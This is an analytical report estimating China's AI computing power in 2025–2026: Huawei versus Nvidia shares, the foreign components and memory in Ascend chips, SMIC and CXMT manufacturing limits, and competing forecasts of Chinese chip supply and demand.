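Rented chips belong in the total if it measures the computing power available to Chinese companies, but not if it measures what China owns. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) leaves them out because it tracks ownership. Rented capacity is less secure than owned capacity because other customers can use the same chips, and since November 2026 a US rule has required licences for some rental arrangements.

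ChinaTalk also doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter much, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are more likely to be an obstacle. The reader has the better argument, because the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and the developer's distance from them makes little difference. Training across several rented sites would be much harder.

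Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how many of them work in large clusters. If many don't, the domestic share of usable computing power is higher than 50%, though Huawei's chips also fall short of their rated speed.

### Which company adds the most computing power?

A stock of chips changes slowly because chips from 2021 count as much as chips from last month. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. It attributed this to the halt in official Nvidia exports.

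Weighting chips by computing power raises the domestic share of official sales. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Huawei produced 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei supplied about 17% of the two companies' chips. Its share of their combined computing power was about 31% if nearly all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, and lower if many were H800s.

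Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025. Nvidia's H20 sales stopped that April. Even if all of Huawei's chips had been the weaker 910B, they would have added 269,000 H100e, more computing power than all the H20s China ever bought. IDC's unit count for the year was 2.2 million cards for Nvidia and 812,000 for Huawei, so which company came first depends on whether chips are measured by computing power or by units.

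Epoch AI's ownership data excludes smuggled chips, which could put Nvidia back ahead of Huawei. In ChinaTalk's stock, Huawei's chips total 701,000 H100e and Nvidia's legal chips total 441,000, so Nvidia leads if more than 260,000 H100e of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's lower bound for smuggled chips is 290,000 H100e. Nvidia was therefore probably still the largest source of the computing power physically in China at the end of 2025, although most of its strong chips had arrived illegally.

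For 2025 alone, the estimates are too uncertain to show whether China got more computing power from Nvidia or Huawei chips. Nvidia's legal sales early in the year came to perhaps 75,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, for a total of 555,000. Huawei's 800,000 chips were equivalent to between 269,000 and about 615,000 H100e, depending on how many were 910Cs.

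Epoch AI's estimates of China's share of the world's computing power offer a rough check on these amounts. Its ownership data put that share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips mainland customers had bought. Epoch AI's overview gives a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's figures for Huawei and legal imports come to 1.16 million H100e, nearly 6% of a world total of 20 million. Adding the smaller Chinese firms and 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips raises the total to 2.03 million, or 10%. Epoch AI's two percentages cover different periods, so their close match with these totals is partly luck, but smuggling at Epoch AI's median estimate would explain most of the difference between the two percentages.

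### Why IDC's 2026 count can't be weighted

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 would be the natural basis for an up-to-date weighted share, but the total computing power of Nvidia's 678,000 units can't be calculated without a breakdown by product.

The domestic share weighted by computing power has a very wide possible range. Huawei's 572,000 chips might average 0.59 H100e, the average that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Huawei's 2026 production. If IDC's domestic share was 64%, the other Chinese vendors shipped roughly 713,000 chips, which might average 0.17 H100e, as in ChinaTalk's stock. Together, these chips would equal about 457,000 H100e. Leaving AMD out, the domestic share then depends on the average computing power of the Nvidia cards.

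| Average Nvidia card | H100e per card | Nvidia's total H100e | Domestic share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as an H20 | 0.15 | 101,000 | 82% |
| Workstation card as fast as a 950PR | 0.51 | 346,000 | 57% |
| As fast as an H200 | 1.0 | 678,000 | 40% |
| As fast as a B200 | 2.3 | 1.56 million | 23% |

By number of chips, the domestic share on the same basis is 65%. Weighting by computing power raises that share if the average Nvidia card scored less than 0.36 H100e and lowers it if the average was higher. Nvidia's low revenue per card suggests that most of its cards were cheap models, which makes the top two rows more likely. But even a minority of smuggled B200s would raise the average considerably. If a quarter of the cards were B200s and the rest were as fast as an H20, the average would be 0.69 H100e and the domestic share about 49%.

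### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Before any H200s had reached China under the new licences, Grunewald forecast that the country would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this to come from legally imported H200s and about 25% from domestically produced Huawei Ascends. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends made illegally outside China through proxies. He left out rented chips because the renter doesn't own them.

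The forecast was for about 740,000 to 800,000 H100e, assuming each B300 equals 2.3 to 2.5 H100e. Of that, 440,000 to 480,000 would come from H200s and 180,000 to 200,000 from Ascends.

Most of the H200s that Grunewald expected did not arrive. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October equal about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price that Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply for an H100. That fits well with ten buyers receiving about 10,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, so the year's total should be about a fifth of what Grunewald expected.

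By contrast, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship about that many chips. The year isn't over, but IDC's count of 572,000 for the first half makes the figure plausible. Grunewald forecast that Ascends would provide 29% of the combined computing power of H200s and Ascends, but their share now looks closer to 90%.

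That comparison is a little unfair to him, because his 25% covered only Ascends made in China. Epoch AI's total includes about 430,000 910Cs that use foreign memory from stockpiles and smuggling, and their logic dies may be foreign too. Without any 910Cs, Huawei's contribution falls to roughly 540,000 H100e, still about three times the forecast.

His estimate of the total was more accurate than his estimate of the mix. Ascends and H200s total about 980,000 H100e, not counting any smuggled chips, which is within his range of roughly 345,000 to 1.5 million.

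Grunewald's H200 forecast was wrong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. For the Ascends, he expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit how many Huawei could assemble, but Huawei got around part of that shortage with a chip that doesn't use HBM, the 950PR. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, makes up half of Huawei's 2026 production. The new chip that does need HBM, the 950DT, accounts for only about 320,000 units, or 160,000 H100e, slightly less than Grunewald had forecast for all domestically produced Ascends.

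H100e measures computing power but not memory bandwidth, so it doesn't reflect this compromise. Huawei's 750,000 950PRs add more than twice as much rated computing power to China's total as the 950DTs do, but slightly less memory bandwidth.

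## How much of a Chinese AI chip is made in China?

Market statistics usually assign an AI chip to the country of the company that sells it. Every Huawei Ascend therefore counts as domestic, including 910Cs with logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei's newer chips have more Chinese parts. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, about two-thirds probably have both Chinese logic dies and Chinese memory. But only 16% have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the factories that make the Chinese parts all rely on imported machines.

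### What is inside a 910C

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their components, did the 910C teardown mentioned earlier. It examined several 910Cs in 2025, and according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), their memory was an older type of HBM. A few samples can't show what proportion of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

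TSMC stopped openly supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions. Epoch AI says that Huawei got around the restrictions in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that he had not been able to confirm that figure himself.

Estimates of the number of dies also differ. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who said TSMC had made more than 2 million, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 2.9 million. Both are compatible with Huawei spending $500 million. Assuming a wafer cost about $10,000, that would buy 50,000 wafers, each with room for about 80 dies. Two million good dies would then require a yield of 50%, and 2.9 million would require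 73%. Nvidia's yield on TSMC's 7 nm process was 41.5% in 2020, when the process was newer, and Nvidia's dies were larger.

Suppliers shipped the dies and memory to China separately, so packaging probably takes place there. CSIS's industry sources said in early 2025 that about a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging.

| Stage | 910Cs that TechInsights opened | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei | Huawei |
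| Logic dies | TSMC, Taiwan | SMIC, China |
| Memory | Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea | Probably Chinese in the 950PR; Chinese or smuggled in the 950DT |
| Packaging | Probably China | Probably China |
| Lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | ASML, Netherlands |

### How long the foreign parts last

Chinese buyers had months of warning before the US restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The plan leaked in August 2024, and the US announced the controls on 2 December and brought them into full effect on 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung, and that about 7 million of Samsung's arrived in the last month. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging.

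In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year and Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI's later accounts have the HBM lasting into 2026, and anyone can reproduce the calculation:

1. The 13 million stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%, or 166 million.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used some of it in 300,000 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, these took 122 million gigabytes.
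3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, at 160 gigabytes per working chip once failures are included.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to the 2026 estimate because some of the 2025 production used smuggled HBM, which left more HBM in the stockpile. This brings the estimate to 430,000 910Cs, which would use up the stockpile.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the memory. The stockpile would be enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks, and for 410,000 if it got 90%.

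A similar calculation for logic dies shows that TSMC can't have made all of those in the 910C. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so if a fifth were lost in packaging, Huawei needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies for those two years. TSMC's 2.9 million could have covered all of them, but the 430,000 910Cs of 2026 need another 1.1 million dies. Unless Huawei had another foreign source, SMIC must have made at least 600,000 of the dies over the three years, and considerably more if TSMC's total was closer to 2 million.

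### The 2026 Ascends by source of memory

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The computing power figures below are based on the scores given earlier for each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Units | Share of units | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 50% | 379,000 | 43% |
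| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 29% | 340,000 | 39% |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 121,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 40,000 | 5% |
| All | | 1.5 million | 100% | 880,000 | 100% |

How much of this production is domestic depends on the definition.

| A chip counts as domestic if | Units | H100e | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company sells it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
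| Its logic dies are also Chinese | At least 71% | At least 61% | At least 64% |
| Its memory is Chinese too | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| That memory is HBM | 16% | 14% | 25% |

The second row counts only the 950s, although some 910Cs have SMIC dies as well.

The 66% depends mostly on the 950PR's memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that describes it as HBM developed by Huawei. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI is probably right. If the memory were HBM in 16-gigabyte stacks, 750,000 of the chips would need 6 million stacks, but Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on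 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

The LPDDR may not be Chinese either. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart phones with Huawei's latest Kirin processor. One model had recent Samsung LPDDR, and another came with either Samsung or CXMT memory. If every 950PR used Samsung memory, the share of Ascends with both Chinese logic and Chinese memory would fall from 66% to 16%. Huawei has not named its supplier, but 66% is more likely because CXMT was already making enough LPDDR in early 2026 for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs.

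The product mix is uncertain too. TrendForce cites an EE Times China report that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and a total capacity of 1.6 million Ascends. If the same 80,000 950DTs used smuggled memory, about 58% of the Ascends would have both Chinese logic and Chinese memory.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory, allegedly sold HBM into China. Epoch AI treats their unusually high revenue as payment for smuggled memory and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. But Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites people familiar with the market who said HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough memory for 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. Patel and colleagues,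 who first exposed the two distributors, thought this particular trade had stopped by September 2025.

### Where the other designers have their chips made

MERICS's view is that all Chinese AI chip companies depend on SMIC, and the evidence for this is strongest for Cambricon. Patel and colleagues expected Cambricon to benefit from SMIC capacity that Huawei would free up by building its own factories. The 虎嗅网 estimate quoted earlier put Cambricon's share of SMIC's 7 nm-class N+2 capacity at 9% to 11%.

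SMIC probably makes the current high-end chips of T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon. The evidence is MERICS's general statement and the US Foundry Rule, adopted in January 2025, which CSIS expected to stop Chinese AI companies from using TSMC for chips above the US performance limits. This evidence does not show who made the three firms' older or weaker chips, which could account for a good part of the 830,000 chips that ChinaTalk credits to them.

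T-Head and Cambricon probably get a smaller share of their memory than of their logic from Chinese manufacturers. The Investor reported that both were testing CXMT's HBM and could start using it in products in 2027, so any HBM in the chips they sold in 2026 was probably foreign. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the HBM stockpile, which would leave 2.6 million stacks for all other companies.

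A stricter definition would greatly reduce the domestic share of the whole market. IDC gave Huawei 28% of the chips shipped in the first half of 2026, and all Chinese vendors together had about 64%. If 66% of Huawei's chips had Chinese logic and memory, they made up about 18% of the market. The domestic share would then be 54% if every other Chinese chip also qualified and 18% if none did. (This applies Epoch AI's mix for the whole year to the first six months, before the 950DT was due.)

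### What SMIC can make without the best machines

Chip factories use lithography machines to print patterns on wafers with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose 193-nanometre light can't print the finest lines directly.

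SMIC makes up for this with extra steps. Ahmad and Wagner inferred from cross-sections of the Kirin processor how SMIC produces the smallest features on N+3, its newest process. It prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the guide lines, which leaves two lines of film for each original. Repeating this gives four lines for each original, spaced 32 nanometres apart.

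The method works well enough for N+3 to match the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm-class process. The density measurements don't support a Chinese claim, repeated by TrendForce, that N+3 is comparable to a 5 nm-class process. The extra steps add cost and create more chances for defects. The Kirin processor also uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt. The difference comes partly from Apple's better design and partly from its use of newer TSMC processes.

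AI chips are harder to make on N+3 than phone chips because their dies are much bigger. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. Huawei had started mass production of the 950PR on N+3 that same quarter, so the judgment was too strong, at least for a company willing to accept high costs. TechInsights may well be right that yields are low, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has published them.

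Huawei reduced the problem by making the dies smaller. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on the larger die at about 20% in early 2025, although the Financial Times reported 40%. Applying the yield rule given earlier to the 20% figure gives an estimate of Huawei's gain, assuming that N+3 has the same defect density as the older N+2.

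| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 38% |
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 54 |
| Good silicon per wafer | 10,600 mm² | 21,700 mm² |

Each wafer produces more than three times as many good dies and twice as much working silicon, which helps explain why Huawei accepted a chip with a lower H100e than the 910C.

Estimates of SMIC's total capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which they considered more than enough for the available memory. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect Chinese factories to reach even 20,000 until 2027. The estimates may cover different production lines, but the gap is large enough to change which component limits Chinese output.

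### China's first high-bandwidth memory

CXMT already makes ordinary computer memory in large volumes and had 10% of the world market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Stacking memory dies into HBM is the difficult part. Thousands of copper-filled holes through the silicon connect the dies, and one bad layer or connection can ruin the whole stack.

Sources told Reuters in October 2026 that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A small difference in how often each layer works can produce this gap. If all eight layers of a stack must work, a 25% yield means that each layer works 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means about 96%. At 84% per layer, only 12% of 12-layer stacks would work. This is probably one reason Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes of memory in eight-layer stacks, rather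 than the full version's 144 gigabytes.

CXMT's schedule slipped during the year. DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 that year. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later cited industry sources who said the memory was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters' sources said CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and would start limited production by the end of the year.

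This makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM look too high for 2026. Each chip has four HBM stacks, so with packaging losses Huawei would need about 1.2 million good stacks. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so HBM3E wafers started in November or December can't contribute to chips finished in 2026. The memory would have to come from earlier production of HBM3, and there is little sign that CXMT or XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produced that much.

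If there were only enough Chinese HBM for 60,000 950DTs, Huawei's total would drop to 1.32 million chips. The fraction with Chinese HBM would fall from 16% to 5%. The fraction with Chinese logic and memory would fall less, from 66% to 61%, because most of it comes from the 950PR.

The outlook for HBM supply is better in 2027. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a Korean report that CXMT is converting about 20% of its memory output to HBM, more than twice the 8.6% used in Epoch AI's estimate. CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, but HBM3-class memory should be good enough for the 950DT. YMTC, which has mainly made storage chips, could become another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* says that YMTC plans to use half of a new plant's capacity for ordinary memory and to work with Chinese partners on stacking.

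For now, the shortage is raising the price of Chinese AI chips. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar increased their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026, according to Reuters. If Chinese vendors had half the market by revenue and raised their prices by 35% while sales volumes and foreign prices stayed the same, their revenue share would rise to 57%.

### Imported machines and materials

None of the 1.5 million Ascends would count as made in China if the machines used to make them also had to be Chinese. SMIC prints its advanced chips on ASML's DUV machines. CSIS's sources said in late 2024 that SMIC already had enough of these for 85,000 wafers a month across its advanced lines, including those at 14 nm. A shortage of American machines for etching, depositing thin films and inspecting wafers held back its 7 nm production. SMIC makes fine lines without EUV, which takes many extra etching and deposition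 steps, so it needs more of these machines than a factory with EUV would.

SMIC found many of the missing machines inside China. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment legally by telling the sellers it was only for less advanced chips. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC acquired machines from both companies and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan by early 2025. These machines allowed SMIC to plan for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, although that production would use American equipment.

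CXMT is in a similar position. Patel and colleagues found that it could still buy leading Japanese equipment for making the holes through HBM dies, and that older machines could bond the layers, though more slowly. Both companies also import chemicals and materials that have only one supplier, according to SemiAnalysis.

Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and CSIS puts it at 40% for etching and thin-film deposition. Most of these sales were probably for older processes, so the figures are weak evidence of how much Chinese equipment is used to make AI chips. In 2026, Chinese toolmakers moved closer to supplying the equipment needed for AI chips. In March, Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, introduced a machine for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies through tiny copper pads. Naura and two smaller firms are also developing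 equipment to assemble HBM.

Chinese factories were buying more foreign bonding machines at the same time. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. US export controls don't cover most bonding equipment, so Chinese buyers have less reason to accept unproven local machines.

Foreign lithography machines will probably take the longest to replace. Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but they used parts from old ASML machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

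## Can Chinese chipmakers meet China's demand for computing power?

Bernstein forecasts that Chinese suppliers will be able to deliver $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than the $88 billion that buyers in China will want to spend. Three American analyses instead forecast a large and lasting deficit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects that percentage to fall. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates the American advantage in computing power made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times.

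These claims can all be true because Bernstein compares Chinese supply with Chinese budgets, while the others compare it with American supply. Chinese chipmakers could fill every order from Chinese companies, and China could still have only a twentieth as much computing power as the United States.

### Three meanings of demand

China's demand for AI chips can mean:

- the chips that Chinese buyers actually purchase
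- the chips they would purchase at current prices if sellers had enough and both governments allowed it
- the computing power they would need to match foreign rivals

Companies can't buy more chips than are supplied, so the domestic share of purchases can't show whether there is a shortage. Purchase figures also leave out any orders that a government blocked. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Beijing later allowed H200 orders only for specific institutions and uses.

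Economists usually use "demand" to mean the purchases buyers want to make, which an analyst has to estimate. Demand in this sense depends on buyers' budgets, unlike the computing power needed to match a rival. A company might need a million chips to compete with Google but have the money for only 50,000.

### Bernstein's forecast of a surplus

The fullest public version of Bernstein's forecast is a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. AIgazine adds the demand figure for 2027. Neither source gives a demand figure for 2026, so the one in the table is an estimate based on steady growth between 2025 and 2027.

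| Year | Chinese supply | Demand in China | Supply as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $37 billion | 43% |
| 2026 | $19 billion | about $50 billion | about 38% |
| 2027 | $39 billion | $69 billion | 57% |
| 2028 | $91 billion | $88 billion | 103% |

The forum post also gives Chinese companies a 58% share in 2025, which doesn't match $16 billion out of $37 billion but does match the sales that probably took place. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues calculated that if no H20s were sold after the ban, supply would fall $12.6 billion short of the $39.5 billion buyers wanted. Almost none were sold, so buyers got about $27 billion of chips, and $16 billion is 59% of that. Chinese suppliers therefore accounted for nearly three-fifths of purchases in 2025 but met only about two-fifths of demand.

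The difference is larger for 2026. AIgazine reports that Bernstein expected Huawei to earn roughly $12 billion and hold half the market, which implies total market sales of about $24 billion.

| Meaning of demand, 2026 | Amount | Chinese supply | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases made | $24 billion | $19 billion | 79% |
| Purchases wanted | about $50 billion | $19 billion | about 38% |
| Matching Nvidia's output | 23 million H100e | 0.88 million H100e (Huawei only) | 4% |

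The 79% is Bernstein's widely quoted domestic share of "about 80%". On Bernstein's figures, local supply would meet less than half of China's demand, but KrASIA presented the 80% as the share that local supply could meet.

Bernstein's supply figure for 2026 was probably too low. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends that year. At the $13,500 per chip implied by Bernstein's 2025 estimate, they would bring Huawei about $20 billion, and Huawei has since raised its prices. Adding Bernstein's $7 billion for the other Chinese vendors gives $27 billion, or a little over half of what buyers wanted, which is still a serious shortage. In June, TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* described a growing imbalance between demand and supply, and the year's price increases also suggest a shortage.

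The surplus in 2028 depends on Chinese supply rising 2.3-fold from 2027, while demand rises by 28%. If supply only doubled, it would reach $78 billion and leave a $10 billion shortage. Growth on that scale is conceivable, since Morgan Stanley expects advanced factory capacity to double over the same year, but a delay of a few months at one factory could erase the surplus.

Even then, Bernstein doesn't expect Chinese chips to replace all foreign ones. It forecasts that Chinese companies will sell $82 billion of chips at home, or 93% of the market, and foreign suppliers about $6 billion. The remaining $9 billion of Chinese chips would have to be exported or go unsold.

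The demand figure deserves as much doubt as the supply figure. *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (Ma, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis now expects the world to spend $758 billion on AI accelerators in 2028. Bernstein's $88 billion forecast for Chinese demand is 12% of that. Chinese suppliers could meet domestic demand in 2028 partly because Chinese companies plan to buy so little.

McGuire argues that Chinese companies' budgets are small because they can't get the chips to fill bigger data centres. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. If McGuire is right, more supply would lead to bigger budgets, which would keep delaying the surplus.

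There is some evidence for this. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a Bernstein estimate that Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026. If half of that went on chips, these three companies would spend more on them than the $50 billion estimated above for the whole country. But some of the money pays for data centres abroad, and Huawei also builds chip factories, so the comparison is only suggestive.

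### Estimating demand from what the chips do

ChinaTalk estimated how much AI work China does and how many chips that work requires, without using budgets. The result was 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the total from its separate count of chips. Different people made the two estimates and didn't compare numbers until both were done.

The calculation has four steps.

1. **Chips at work on inference.** ChinaTalk estimates the use of chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and so on, and converts it to chips. Businesses that connect their own software to AI models account for the largest category, about 50,000 H100e. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps take 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses 45,000. The total is 237,000 H100e running continuously.

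2. **Chips installed for inference.** Some chips are idle at night or kept free for busy periods. ChinaTalk assumes that 55% are working at any moment, so the installed base is 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000. (It calls this percentage utilisation, but here the word means the share of chips at work and not the share of a chip's rated speed.)

3. **Chips for training.** ChinaTalk starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises the figure by half to allow for under-reporting, and builds up a national total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80% provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs 128,000 chips.

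4. **All the chips China has.** The 558,000 chips from steps 2 and 3 are the fewest that could do the work. ChinaTalk assumes they are only 20% of the total, because other chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The 20% has little evidence behind it beyond conversations with experts, and it moves the answer more than anything else.

| Share of all chips in use | Total H100e |
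|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

ChinaTalk writes that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by 507,000 H100e, while going from 29% to 30% lowers it by 64,000.

Step 4 also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips "doing anything at a given moment". But the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle overnight and training chips that are idle for eight months a year. Only about 271,000 chips are at work at any moment, 237,000 on inference and about 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's answer.

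Step 1 also has a smaller inconsistency. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e produces 800,000 tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, 300 million casual users at 1,000 tokens a day would need nearly 16,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk allocates them about 1,000. Correcting this adds only 5% to the total, but it weakens the claim that casual users hardly matter.

The close match with the chip count therefore only weakly supports either number. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

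This method also can't measure unmet demand, because it counts only work that Chinese chips already do. It misses users who give up on an overloaded chatbot, for example. If 80% of China's chips really were idle, the country would have enough hardware but would be struggling to use it.

Worldwide use of AI, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. ChinaTalk projects that if China's inference grew as fast and chip utilization stayed at 20%, the country would need 11 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, and Huawei's 880,000 would supply about a tenth of the increase. With no idle capacity, China would need only 2.3 million, fewer than ChinaTalk thinks it already has. The same growth could therefore cause a huge shortage or none, depending on how quickly companies could put idle chips to use. Rising prices and large-scale smuggling suggest that much less than 80% of capacity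 is spare.

### Output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI's comparison is the most detailed. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei to produce 1.5 million.

| | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 |
| H100e per chip | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 |
| Total H100e | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 |

Even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

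The 880,000 H100e includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, which it considers a better guide to sustainable output. It starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, assigns Huawei 75% of the output in 2026, and allows for the five-month production lag. The gap then splits into two parts:

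compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

For 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. Nvidia has far more memory available, and its chips also do more arithmetic per gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Advantage in total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
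| Advantage in bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Advantage in total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The figure of 200 partly reflects when CXMT started. Most of its new capacity arrives late in 2026, and Epoch AI says its two timing adjustments cut Huawei's output from Chinese HBM that year to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The estimate for 2028 is more informative, when Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, against nearly 100 million for Nvidia. More memory would help Huawei less then than it does today, because the chips it pairs with that memory would be much weaker than Nvidia's.

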